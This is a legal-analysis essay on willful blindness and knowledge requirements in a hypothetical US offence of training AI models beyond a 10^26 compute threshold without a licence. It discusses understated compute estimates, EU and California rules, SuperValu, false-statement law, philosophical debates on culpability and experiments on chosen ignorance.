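A prosecutor can answer that the crime is the act of training the model without a licence, and that the missing measurement is only evidence about the defendant's mind. I think that answer is correct but incomplete, because treating every failure to find out as deliberate avoidance would reduce the Supreme Court's two requirements to one. Everyone who strongly suspects a fact without knowing it has failed to find out, so the avoidance element would exclude none of them.

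I think the most defensible position is to require a decision not to measure. A manager who considered measuring and chose not to because of what the result would probably show has acted deliberately, even without turning anything off, but one who never considered it has not, however easy the calculation was. This treats the two software users alike without making the avoidance element redundant. It fits Yi reasonably well and Giovannetti less well, since Posner wanted some effort to avoid learning the truth.

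To prove deliberate avoidance, the prosecutor needs evidence that the executive decided not to find out. If the chief engineer testifies that she offered him a running total of the training compute in the second week and he told her to leave it until after the launch, jurors can judge that decision and his reasons for it. If nobody at the firm remembers the subject coming up, and no document mentions it, jurors should find this element unproven, even if they are sure that he suspected the answer.

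## Handling estimates that are deliberately too low

Some developers will have a figure for their training compute that is too low. Suppose a federal agency asks the firm in the example run how many operations it used, and the firm answers 7.7 × 10^25 when the true total was 1.03 × 10^26. The firm's managers can say that they looked at a number and that it was under the threshold. How much that helps them depends on where the number came from.

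### Four ways to reach the same figure

The error comes from a single input. The firm multiplied the number of chips, their peak speed and the running time by a utilisation of 30%, but actual utilisation was 40%, so the true total was a third higher than the reported one. At least four kinds of developer could have entered 30%.

A developer measured about 30% utilization in small trials on its new cluster and expected the same from the full run. Its engineers then fixed a networking fault, and the cluster ran faster than predicted. The developer honestly believed the run would stay under the threshold, so it lacked the guilty state of mind required for a knowing violation.

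A developer is negligent if it copies 30% from an old planning document when its recent runs have all achieved 40%, and nobody compares the two. An engineer who notices the mismatch, sees that it might put the run over the threshold and lets it pass is reckless. An offence that requires knowledge covers neither the developer nor the engineer.

A manager at another firm remembers that earlier runs achieved at least 40% utilization and knows that the software has improved since, so she thinks the new run will very probably cross the threshold. She tells an analyst to assume 30% and not to look up the old results. This is willful blindness, because she believes the fact is highly probable and has acted to avoid confirming it. The dispute over whether doing nothing can count as avoidance doesn't arise here, since she chose a false input and told the analyst not to check it.

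The last developer read 1.03 × 10^26 on a dashboard and reported 7.7 × 10^25. A prosecutor can use the dashboard record and the testimony of whoever showed it to him to prove that he knew the total, and so does not need to rely on willful blindness. The false report is further evidence against him, because a person who believed the run was under the threshold would have had little reason to change the number.

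In practice, willful blindness may be hard to tell apart from lying. People who choose an input because it gives a total below 10^26 have often seen the total that a realistic input gives. If a spreadsheet shows that someone tried 40%, then 35%, then 30%, that person saw a total of 1.03 × 10^26 and rejected it. Willful blindness applies only to people who chose the low input without calculating the total with a realistic one.

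A deliberately low input also proves less about the belief element than it seems to. Suppose the manager expected utilisation of between 37% and 43%, with every value equally likely. She knew that 30% was too low, but since the run crosses the threshold at about 39%, she should have put the chance of crossing it at about two in three. Many jurors might not call that a high probability. She was dishonest about the estimate but didn't necessarily believe that the firm was breaking the law. For a run planned at five times the threshold, cutting utilisation from 40% to 30% wouldn't bring the total near 10^26, so anyone who reported a figure below the threshold would have to falsify much more.

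A forecast that was honest when made can become dishonest to repeat once training starts. At 40% utilisation, the example run would pass 7.7 × 10^25 operations on its fifty-seventh day, with more than two weeks to go. An engineer who saw the count that day would know the forecast for the whole run was already too low. If the firm repeated the old figure to the agency a week later, it could no longer rely on its trial results.

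### The European margin of 30%

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as their "best judgement" is that the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. It allows this because precise estimates are difficult, especially before training ends. It still expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The Commission's margin applies to the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the arithmetic is the same at 10^26. If a firm reports 8.0 × 10^25, the margin extends up to

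8.0 × 10^25 × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10^26

so a developer could report a total 20% below the threshold, have a true total just above it, and still have given an acceptably accurate estimate. The example firm's 7.7 × 10^25 narrowly fails this test, because the true total is 33% higher. Had the firm assumed 31% instead of 30%, it would have reported 7.9 × 10^25 and passed. It would also have passed with its original figure if the Commission measured the margin against the true total, since 30% below 1.03 × 10^26 is 7.2 × 10^25.

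The margin allows for imprecise estimates but doesn't raise the threshold. A model trained with 1.04 × 10^26 operations would still be over a limit of 10^26, whatever its developer reported.

Read literally, the Commission's phrase "best judgement" applies to whether the figure is within 30% of the truth, not to whether it is the provider's best estimate. A firm that privately expected 1.03 × 10^26 could therefore argue that it reported 8.0 × 10^25 because, in its best judgement, that was close enough. This is a poor reading of a rule meant for people who are uncertain, and the firm would struggle to document an honest reason for choosing the lower figure. But if Congress copied the sentence into a criminal statute, defence lawyers would try the argument.

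Even without such a margin in American law, a defendant could use the Commission's rule as evidence. If a regulator accepts errors of 30% as normal, an error of about 25% doesn't by itself suggest intent. The prosecutor has to show why this particular estimate was low.

### Disputes over what counts

A developer can also lower the total by leaving out part of the work. Suppose that before the run, the example firm used another of its models, with 200 billion active parameters, to write 20 trillion tokens of training text. It kept the best 2 trillion and published none of them. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so this used

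2 × (200 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 operations.

Under the European Commission's approach, the firm should count all of this, including the text it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. The firm's total rises to 1.11 × 10^26, so its reported 7.7 × 10^25 is about 30% too low. If the firm counted only the text it kept, it would add 8 × 10^23.

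Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data. They compare synthetic text to any other dataset, because a developer can store it and use it to train a different model. They also point out that an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act poses a difficulty for their position, because it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission follows the recital, except for synthetic data that anyone can access.

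The two approaches agree more closely when a model generates training material for itself. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to train on it. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because its results depended on the state of the model at that moment. A developer that left out the search would omit more than 99% of the computation.

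American law has less detail. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. It covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't lower its total by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

| Work done | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California Legislature |
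|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private training text | Count, including discarded text | Leave out if other models could use it | Not stated |
| Generating publicly accessible text | Leave out | Leave out | Not stated |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Not stated |
| Combining ten models of 10^25 each into one | Apparently 10^26 | 10^25 | Not stated |

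The last row has the largest gap. When a developer builds a "mixture-of-experts" model from existing models, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component's compute. They concede that a developer could hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, although they have seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The Commission would include the compute used to produce the weights that the developer combined.

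Because experts disagree on these points, an engineer can have good reasons for a low figure, but a dishonest engineer can also choose a low figure first and then cite whichever expert opinion supports it.

### Relying on a reading the firm did not believe

Suppose the example run had achieved 37.5% utilisation. The run itself would have used 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and generating the synthetic text would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26. The statute refers only to operations "used to train" the model. The firm's lawyers tell the chief executive that generating the text almost certainly counts, but that the wording is unclear and some experts disagree. He leaves out the operations used to generate the text and reports 9.6 × 10^25.

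The closest authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), which concerned prescription drug prices. Medicare and Medicaid often cap what they pay a pharmacy at its "usual and customary" charge to the public. SuperValu and another chain, Safeway, ran discount programmes for years but reported their higher retail prices. Whistleblowers sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. They had evidence that the companies thought the discounted prices were their usual and customary ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

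The companies won in the Seventh Circuit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement*, the court held that they had not acted knowingly, because their reading of the phrase was "objectively reasonable" and no authoritative guidance had warned them against it. Under that approach, the chief executive in the compute case would probably win too. He could cite Erben and colleagues to support his reading, and it wouldn't matter that he had never believed it.

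The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The test is what the defendant thought when submitting the claim, not what a reasonable person might have thought or what the defendant's lawyers came up with later. A company that understood "usual and customary" correctly is not excused because others might have honestly misunderstood it. The companies also argued that they had at most misstated the law. The Court answered that they had made a statement about their own prices, not about what the phrase meant. Similarly, a developer that reports 9.6 × 10^25 operations is making a statement about its own training run.

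Ambiguity alone would not protect the chief executive, at least in a civil case of this kind. Three differences make SuperValu less useful to a criminal prosecutor. The False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include recklessness. Its version of deliberate ignorance requires awareness of only a "substantial risk", which is less than the high probability required under Global-Tech. And before the Supreme Court considered what SuperValu believed, a trial judge had decided that the discounted prices were the usual and customary ones. In a criminal case, the court would first have to decide whether the statute counted synthetic text. Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If the court did so here, the run would have been legal at 9.6 × 10^25, regardless of what the chief executive privately thought.

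When SuperValu's case went to trial, the company argued that nobody had defined "usual and customary price" at the time, and employees testified that they had not believed price-matching discounts set it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Federal Jury Finds No Liability for SuperValu in FCA Case* (2025). Jurors still found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims, but it avoided liability because they also found that the claims had caused the government no loss, as Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025) explains. The judge refused the whistleblowers a new trial in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025). A developer could not rely on the same defence, since training without a licence would be a crime whether or not the government lost money. Recklessness was enough for jurors to find that SuperValu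 had acted knowingly, so the verdict doesn't show whether they thought anyone there actually knew the claims were false.

### How investigators find the bias

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both a hardware estimate and a model-based one and compare them. For 23 models with enough published data, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and Erben and colleagues consider a gap of more than tenfold implausible. The example firm understated its total by a factor of 1.33, which is smaller than that average difference, so a regulator looking only for unusual gaps would not notice it.

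Their proposal for combining the estimates could even help the firm. They suggest deciding whether a model is over the threshold by taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. With a hardware estimate of 7.7 × 10^25 and a model-based estimate of 1.03 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 8.9 × 10^25. A deliberately low hardware estimate would pull the official total under the threshold, even though the model-based estimate was accurate.

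Investigators with access to the firm's own records can check a low estimate much more accurately. At 30% utilisation, this cluster could have trained an 800-billion-parameter model on only about 16 trillion tokens in 75 days. If the data team's records show that the model was trained on 21.4 trillion, the cluster must have achieved about 40%. To hide the higher utilisation, the firm would also have to falsify its token count or parameter count, but an expert can read the parameter count from the finished model's files.

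Cloud and energy records are better at exposing false inputs other than utilisation, such as training time. A firm could also reach 7.7 × 10^25 by using the correct utilisation and claiming that it trained for only 56 days. The cloud provider's invoices would contradict that claim, and electricity records would show the cluster drawing power for 75 days. But neither would necessarily expose a false utilisation figure, because the chips and dates in the estimate would be correct. Cloud providers might get closer to the true figure by analysing data traffic between the chips, although Erben and colleagues say this also gives only an upper limit on the size of a run.

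Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This might catch a developer that reported a tenth of its true total, but it is far too crude to detect one that understated its total by a quarter, because developers differ in the quality of their data and methods.

These checks can show that a figure was wrong, but the prosecutor also has to show that somebody meant it to be. An unexplained change of method is useful evidence. If a firm used measured utilisation for its last three models and switched to an assumed 30% for the first one that might need a licence, jurors will want to know why. The same is true if it counted synthetic data while its totals were far below the threshold and stopped once they came close. The firm would have a better explanation if it had changed its method for all its models at once, on the advice of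 an outside engineer who didn't know which totals were near the threshold.

Private forecasts are probably the best evidence, because they show what the firm believed when it had a reason to be accurate. Suppose the firm rented its chips for exactly 75 days to train on 21.4 trillion tokens. It could finish in that time only at about 40% utilisation. If the firm gave its investors a completion date based on 40% and gave the agency a compute total based on 30% in the same week, it would be hard to argue that the firm believed both figures.

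The direction of past errors can also help show whether low estimates are deliberate. Honest estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low. If errors in each direction were equally likely and independent, five low estimates in a row would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Such a run would at most suggest intent, since a team could repeat the same innocent mistake.

A colleague may report that the figure is false. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose violations, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An analyst who only calculates training compute might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

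### Liability for the false figure itself

18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement need not be under oath, and the usual maximum sentence is five years. A false statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision. A false compute total would be material, for example, if the total determined whether the firm needed a licence.

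The liar who saw 1.03 × 10^26 on the dashboard and reported 7.7 × 10^25 has knowingly made a false statement. The honest and careless developers have not, because they believed what they reported. The Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" also requires defendants to have known their conduct was unlawful. An executive who invents a figure for a licensing agency will find it hard to deny knowing this was unlawful.

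The manager who ordered the analyst to assume 30% expected utilisation of at least 40%. If the firm reported only a total, the prosecutor might have to rely on willful blindness to show that she knew it was false. But if the report also said that the firm "expected utilisation of 30%", she knew that statement was false. The prosecutor could charge her with a false statement about her own expectation, without having to prove what she believed about the total or even that the run crossed 10^26. For a run within 3% of the threshold, this case could be much easier to win than one for the licensing offence.

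A firm that reports nothing has made no false statement under Section 1001, and courts generally don't convict someone of concealing a fact by silence unless they had a legal duty to disclose it. The section also doesn't usually cover a false figure that a firm gives only to a state government.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers, which must publish a safety framework, also may not mislead people about whether they are following it. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Lawmakers added that exception while the bill was pending, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

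A developer's statement has to be both made in good faith and reasonable. The honest developer would probably meet both conditions because it has trial results to support its estimate. The careless developer acted in good faith, but its estimate is hard to call reasonable because its own recent results contradicted it. California can therefore penalize a merely negligent false statement, although only large developers face its civil penalties.

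Neither prohibition mentions training compute, so a false total would not violate SB 53 by itself. The state attorney general would have to connect it to a subject the law covers. That might be possible if a large developer had promised in its safety framework to run extra tests on any model above 10^26 operations, and then used the figure of 7.7 × 10^25 to claim it had kept the promise.

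## Whether refusing to measure is as blameworthy as knowing

An executive who refuses to hear a compute total may not know it, but a jury can still convict them of the same knowing offence as an executive who knows the total and falsifies it. The usual justification is moral. In Global-Tech, the U.S. Supreme Court said the "traditional rationale" for willful blindness is that people who shield themselves from the facts are "just as culpable" as people who know them. The Court cited a 1954 article on English law that found no real doubt on the point, but philosophers and criminal lawyers have since raised many doubts.

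### The argument in steps

The argument starts with a claim about blame and ends with a claim about law:

1. People who knowingly commit an offence are culpable because they put their own aims ahead of the interests the law protects.
2. People who think they are very probably committing the offence, and avoid finding out, disregard those interests just as much.
3. They therefore deserve the same blame.
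4. Courts may therefore convict them under a statute that requires knowledge.

*Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) compares two people who commit the same act in exactly the same circumstances, except that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The claim is that the willfully ignorant person is at least as culpable. Sarch rejects a looser version, which would compare the ignorant person with anyone who could be guilty of the knowing offence. For example, a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may know about it and still not be very culpable. A slightly careless accountant might deserve as much blame as she does, but it would be absurd to treat the accountant as knowing about the fraud.

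For the example run, the right comparison is between two chief executives of the same unlicensed firm. One reads 1.03 × 10^26 on a counter and lets the run continue. The other's chief engineer, who watched the previous cluster, has told him that the chance of crossing the threshold is about 90%. She offers him a running total, and he tells her not to bother.

Other things being equal, a person who is surer of doing wrong is more culpable. Simons illustrates this with two couriers, one almost certain that a package contains drugs and the other putting the chance at 20%. So, leaving aside his refusal to measure, the executive who is 90% sure is slightly less culpable than the one who read the counter. An executive who is also 90% sure, but wants the total and can't get it because a fault corrupted the logs, is less culpable to the same degree. He may be reckless, but he isn't willfully blind,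 because he has a blameless reason for not knowing. If the willfully blind executive is as culpable as the knowing one, his refusal to measure must make up the difference.

The difference in certainty between willful blindness and knowledge depends on how willful blindness is defined. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, describe three tourists whom a stranger pays to carry suitcases to America. He won't say what is inside, but the tourists know that two of the three suitcases are empty. Each tourist therefore sees at most a one-in-three chance of carrying drugs, but Husak and Callender think they can still be willfully ignorant because they have good reason to be suspicious. The Global-Tech test requires a higher probability than that, so the difference in certainty is smaller under it. This makes the claim of equal blame easier to defend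 in court than in much of the philosophical literature.

### Three executives who refused the total

Suppose three unlicensed firms each carry out the example run. Each chief executive puts the chance of crossing 10^26 at 90% and turns down a free running total of the compute used. The first, the evasive executive, wants to say later that he didn't know he needed a licence. The second, the secretive executive, is afraid that the figure would leak to a competitor. The third, the determined executive, would have trained the model whatever the number was, so he sees no point in hearing it. The Ninth Circuit requires no particular motive and would let a jury convict any of them.

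Husak and Callender would count only the evasive executive as willfully ignorant. On their definition, a willfully ignorant person has good grounds for suspicion, passes up a quick, reliable and ordinary way of learning the truth, and does so to have a defence if caught. But they would not convict the executive of a knowing offence on that basis.

Husak and Callender found only one explicit argument for equal blame, by the criminal-law scholars Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce, who wrote that no honest person would avoid the truth for fear of learning that a plan was illegal. Husak and Callender agree but point out that dishonest people aren't all equally culpable. Since nobody has a satisfactory theory for measuring degrees of culpability, they suspend judgement, though they expect that some willfully ignorant people are less culpable than knowing ones, some are equally culpable and a few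 are worse.

They do accept that a person who refuses to look may know the truth anyway. They imagine that Smith and Jones each have a gem that looks and feels like a diamond. Smith has no way to test his. Jones has a ruby and believes that only a diamond would scratch it, but he doesn't want to find out. The two have the same evidence, so either both know that they have a diamond or neither does. By the same reasoning, refusing a running total can't turn a 90% belief into knowledge. Whatever their motives, either all three executives knew or none did, depending on whether the engineer's forecast was good enough evidence for knowledge.

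One of their reasons for doubting equal blame does not fit AI developers well. They observe that the willfully ignorant defendant is almost always a drug "mule", because the people who organise the smuggling can hardly avoid knowing about it. A hired courier plays a small part and arguably deserves a lighter sentence. In a company, the positions are often reversed, because the engineers see the figures while the executive who ordered the training run and gains most from it can stay ignorant. Sarch opens his book with a case like this, in which the head of a carmaker suspects his managers of faking emissions tests, turns down an internal investigation and orders his advisers never to raise the subject again.

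Lawyers are a difficult case for the view that avoiding the truth is always blameworthy. Luban (1999) writes in *Contrived Ignorance* that criminal defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they did it. They ask what evidence the police have, and they cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. Luban distinguishes foxes, who plan a wrong and arrange their own ignorance as a defence, from ostriches, who hide from a fact they don't want to face. The evasive executive is a fox, and Luban's approach would treat him at least as harshly as someone who knew. The secretive executive would probably escape that treatment, because he wasn't preparing a defence. The determined executive is harder to classify, because he was neither scheming nor hiding from anything.

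Deborah Hellman argues in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) that some lawyers and doctors are justified in staying ignorant of whether their clients or patients are telling the truth. She concludes that choosing ignorance is culpable only when the choice is unjustified. To justify his refusal, the secretive executive would have to show that one more person knowing the figure created a real risk.

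Simons describes willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive. He compares it to "depraved heart" murder, in which extreme indifference to life turns a reckless killing into murder even though the killer neither intended nor expected the death. On this account, the evasive executive is as culpable as a knowing one, and the secretive executive is only reckless.

The case of the determined executive shows a tension in Simons's account. If the law requires a culpable reason for not asking, thinking the number irrelevant may not be culpable enough. But Simons also mentions a different rationale, that willfully blind people deserve the same treatment as knowing ones if they would most likely have gone ahead even if they had known. The determined executive clearly meets that test. The evasive one might not, because he may have avoided the total knowing that he would feel obliged to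 stop and apply for a licence once he saw it.

Asking what someone would have done had she known the truth can't replace the belief element. An engineer who honestly expected 32% utilisation might also have carried on had she known, but she is still innocent of a knowing offence. Simons accepts equal blame in principle but distrusts the willful blindness doctrine in practice. He would prefer courts to stop using it until research shows that jurors can apply it accurately and consistently. If they did, a prosecutor would have to prove that each executive actually knew.

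Sarch argues that a willfully ignorant person commits two wrongs by taking the original risk and failing in a duty to find out about it. This moral duty arises when people suspect their own plans may be criminal, so it doesn't depend on a statute requiring developers to measure their compute. Webster, in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, summarises Sarch as concluding that willfully ignorant people are as culpable as knowing ones if they are culpable enough for "a breach of the duty to reasonably inform" themselves.

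Simons recounts an example of Sarch's in which the breach is not serious enough to make ignorance as culpable as knowledge. A drug company suspects that its product will badly harm a few patients, but it doesn't investigate because a study would keep the drug from many others who need it now. That decision may be wrong, but it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing whom it will harm. The executives' breach looks much worse, since the total was free to obtain and would very probably have shown that they needed a licence. On Sarch's view, the evasive and determined executives would be convicted, and so would the secretive one unless hearing the total really endangered the secret. He thinks motives should matter at sentencing, if at all, and not when deciding guilt.

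| | Evasive executive | Secretive executive | Determined executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husak and Callender | Only if he actually knew, though a lesser offence of failing to check could cover him | Only if he actually knew | Only if he actually knew |
| Luban | Convict | Probably acquit | Depends on his reasons |
| Hellman | Convict | Convict, unless hearing the total was a real risk | Convict |
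| Simons, in principle | Convict, though perhaps not if he would have obeyed the number | Acquit | Convict only if what he would have done is the test |
| Sarch | Convict | Convict, unless hearing the total was a real risk | Convict |

Sarch's account seems the most persuasive for a training run. It explains why refusing a total that is easy to get is worse than being unable to get one, and it relies on how easy the check was, which jurors can assess from evidence. Jurors applying a motive test would acquit the secretive executive, who took the same risk as the others and could have removed it in a minute.

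The weak point of Sarch's theory is that it doesn't specify how serious a breach of the duty to find out must be. Jurors who hear about such a duty may convict an executive who should have checked but never suspected anything. Sarch's definition of willful ignorance excludes that executive because it requires actual suspicion, but a prosecutor might not make this clear in closing argument.

Equal blame also doesn't show how much punishment either executive deserves. If knowingly exceeding the threshold by 3% is a fairly minor wrong, then doing so through willful blindness is minor too, and neither could justify 20 years in prison.

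### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Economists and psychologists have tested how people behave when they can avoid learning whom their choices hurt. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published the best-known experiment in 2007. In the control group, 19 participants each chose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1 and getting $5 while the stranger also got $5. Fourteen of them (74%) chose the equal split.

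A second group knew their own payments, again $6 or $5, but not the stranger's. There was a 50% chance that the payments matched the control group's. Otherwise the stranger's amounts were swapped, so that taking $6 also gave the stranger $5. Choosers could click a button to see the stranger's payments for free, but 14 of the 32 (44%) did not. Of the 16 choosers whose payments matched the control group's, only six (38%) picked the equal split.

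These were small groups, but later experiments found the same pattern. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, all in variants of this design. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. When people could avoid the information, the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when experimenters gave it to them.

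Ignorance changed what people did, which is the important point for the dispute about blame. If everyone who avoided the information would have been selfish anyway, giving it to them would have made no difference. Assuming the whole 15.6-point drop in generosity came from the 40% who avoided the information, about 39% of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would have behaved generously if they had known. Judged by what they would have done with knowledge, this large minority is less culpable than people who are knowingly selfish.

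Observers tend to assume that someone who chose not to know would have acted the same way with the knowledge. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews experiments on how people judge willful ignorance. In one, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. If he had chosen to stay ignorant, they thought it more likely that he would have launched it even if he had known. When the experimenters specified what he would have done with the knowledge, whether he had chosen his ignorance mattered less to participants. In another study, participants blamed willfully ignorant people less when the information had been costly to get.

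Across the studies that Kirfel and colleagues review, people blame the willfully ignorant more than those who are ignorant by accident but less than those who know. Public opinion doesn't settle a moral question, but this ranking casts doubt on the view of some courts that willful ignorance and knowledge are obviously equally blameworthy. It fits better with treating willful ignorance as a separate offence with a lower sentence. However, people may blame the willfully ignorant less partly because they assume weaker suspicion, and participants might judge an executive who was 90% sure of the truth more harshly.

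The money experiments are poor evidence about how often a developer would avoid counting its compute. Participants who didn't click faced a 50% chance of hurting the stranger, which wouldn't satisfy the belief element of willful blindness. They broke no law and had a dollar at stake. Many were probably protecting their opinion of themselves, whereas an executive may be worried about prison or a delayed launch. Those larger stakes could make avoidance more tempting, or could make a careful executive insist on seeing the total.

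A company also makes decisions differently from a lone participant in an experiment. Its engineers may need the figures for their own work, its lawyers may demand them, and any of these people can testify later. On the other hand, participants in the experiments could keep only themselves ignorant, while a head of training can know the total and keep it from the chief executive. Sarch argues that when employees culpably keep colleagues ignorant, courts may treat the corporation as having the missing knowledge. That would let a prosecutor charge the firm, but it wouldn't make the uninformed chief executive personally as culpable as the head of training.

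### Whether equal blame lets courts replace the word "knowingly"

Someone could accept that all three executives deserve the same blame as a knowing offender and still object to convicting them. Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case Global-Tech, Justice Kennedy wrote that "judges should not broaden a legislative proscription by analogy". In his view, if Congress required knowledge, a court can't accept a different mental state just because it seems equally bad.

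Kennedy also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. He compared a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids learning that his client is lying when the client testifies that he was not the shooter. Kennedy thought it was not obvious that the two lawyers are equally culpable, and he cited Luban for the possibility that the answer depends on the lawyer's reasons. He thought such a difficult moral question was "best left to the political branches".

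Husak and Callender, whom Kennedy cited, had argued that if "knowingly" requires knowledge, a court may not ignore that requirement just because a defendant who lacked knowledge is equally to blame. They compared this to murder. Many theorists think a gunman who misses is as culpable as one who kills, because only luck separates them. But nobody concludes that a court may convict the first gunman of murder, because murder requires a death.

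They worry that judges will stretch the meaning of "knowledge" for whichever crimes the judges fear most. In Jewell, the Ninth Circuit's case about the car with the secret compartment, the judges relied partly on Congress's aim to deal with the "growing menace" of drug abuse. A judge who believed that unlicensed AI training endangered the public could be tempted to reason in the same way. The worry is not that the willfully ignorant lack fair warning, since a person who avoids a fact to escape an offence knows that the offence exists.

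Sarch accepts that treating a willfully ignorant person as knowing is a legal fiction, but he thinks it can be fair within limits. The defendant's culpability must match, in both kind and degree, the culpability the legislature was targeting. An executive who lied to investors or ignored safety warnings may be very culpable, but under this rule a court couldn't substitute that culpability for knowledge of the compute total. Sarch would have legislatures write the doctrine into statutes where the courts' own arguments for it fall short.

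The main reply to Kennedy is that courts had long used the doctrine, a history the majority relied on. A federal judge who applied it in 1882 told jurors it was a "great misapprehension" that a man may close his eyes when he pleases and then plead that he saw nothing. Other courts applied it to importing contract labourers in 1911 and to hiding a bankrupt's property in 1930 and 1940. Legislators who use a word with an established legal meaning presumably intend that meaning, so a judge who applies it isn't replacing the word they chose.

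Kennedy answered that the Supreme Court itself had never read a statute this way. Congress has also sometimes listed knowledge and willful blindness separately. Husak and Callender cite a 1988 law that protected vehicle owners from losing their property over drug offences committed without their "knowledge, consent, or willful blindness". The last two words would have been unnecessary if everyone had agreed that knowledge included willful blindness, although legislators often add words to be safe.

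The historical reply would be stronger for a new compute offence than it was for the 1970 drug law in Jewell. If Congress wrote "knowingly" into a statute now, some fifteen years after Global-Tech, it could easily add that only actual knowledge counts. Kennedy's remark that equal blame has no force in patent law wouldn't help a criminal defendant either, because it rests on patent law's purpose, which is to promote invention and not to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

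He might not have acquitted the three executives anyway. He thought the law often treats a judgement of probability as knowledge, so a jury might find that an executive who was 90% sure, and had good grounds for it, knew. The dispute would matter more for an executive who put the chance at 70%, because a prosecutor would have trouble calling that knowledge and would need to rely on willful blindness.

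But if a court can convict that executive because "knowingly" has an established meaning, it can rely only on that meaning. Since 2011 the two-part test in Global-Tech has set that meaning, and under it a court cannot convict an executive who saw a serious risk and merely failed to ask.

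## How the doctrine can slide into recklessness or negligence

A jury might convict that executive anyway, because both elements of the Global-Tech test use ordinary words that lawyers and jurors can interpret loosely. If "high probability" is read as "a known risk", the doctrine starts to cover recklessness. If "deliberately avoided" is read as "failed to check", it can cover negligence. Even if no precedent is overruled, a judge can loosen the test by leaving a phrase out of an instruction, and jurors can loosen it in private deliberations without noticing.

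### Who becomes guilty at each step

The table weakens the test one step at a time and applies it to people in the example run, which ended at 1.03 × 10^26 operations. None of them learned the total. The second slide starts again from the proper test.

| Version of the test | What jurors must find | Who becomes guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Global-Tech | Believed it highly probable, and deliberately avoided finding out | A manager who heard that the chance was 90% and had the logging switched off |
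| First slide, step 1 | Thought it more likely than not, and deliberately avoided finding out | A finance director who put the chance at 52% and turned down a free running total so as not to know |
| First slide, step 2 | Knew there was a risk, and was indifferent to it | An engineer who put the chance at one in three and started the run without checking |
| Second slide, step 1 | Believed it highly probable, and failed to check | A chief executive who heard that the chance was 90% and never thought of asking for a total |
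| Second slide, step 2 | Should have realised it, and failed to check | A team that copied last year's estimate and never thought about the threshold |

The finance director's verdict depends on how jurors interpret the word "highly". Judges rarely define it, and a 52% chance can correctly be called "probable". Convicting the engineer requires a larger departure from the doctrine, because jurors must also drop the avoidance element.

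If jurors ask only whether the engineer knew of a risk, the willful blindness test is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness but omits some of its requirements. Under the Code, people are reckless only if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and if taking it was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Without those requirements, the engineer would have less protection than someone charged with recklessness, and would still face the sentence for a knowing crime.

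Some jury instructions already come close to this. Simons criticises one from United States v. Henry, a 2018 case about exporting ablative (heat-shielding) materials without a licence. The judge told jurors they could find knowledge if the defendant was aware of a high probability that the exports were unlawful and acted with "deliberate disregard of that fact". The instruction kept the belief element, but "deliberate disregard" is nearly the Code's phrase for recklessness. The Second Circuit upheld the instruction.

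The chief executive in the second slide was aware of a 90% chance, so he isn't negligent. He would already be guilty under the Code's definition of knowledge, which has no avoidance element. Dropping that element therefore doesn't by itself turn the doctrine into negligence. The danger is that if jurors' only question about his conduct is whether he checked, they will naturally ask whether a sensible person would have checked, and stop thinking about what he believed.

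The doctrine is more likely to slide into negligence in a compute case because the calculation is so easy. A prosecutor can do it in front of the jury in a few seconds, and a team that copied last year's estimate will then look guilty even if nobody on it suspected anything.

Appeals courts have sometimes used similar reasoning. Simons cites a First Circuit decision from 2000 that approved a willful-blindness instruction where warning signs would have put "a reasonably prudent person" on notice to inquire. Later First Circuit decisions reject that language. In 2014 the Eleventh Circuit let prosecutors prove either of two alternatives. One was that the defendant "purposely contrived to avoid learning" all the facts, which required no particular level of suspicion.

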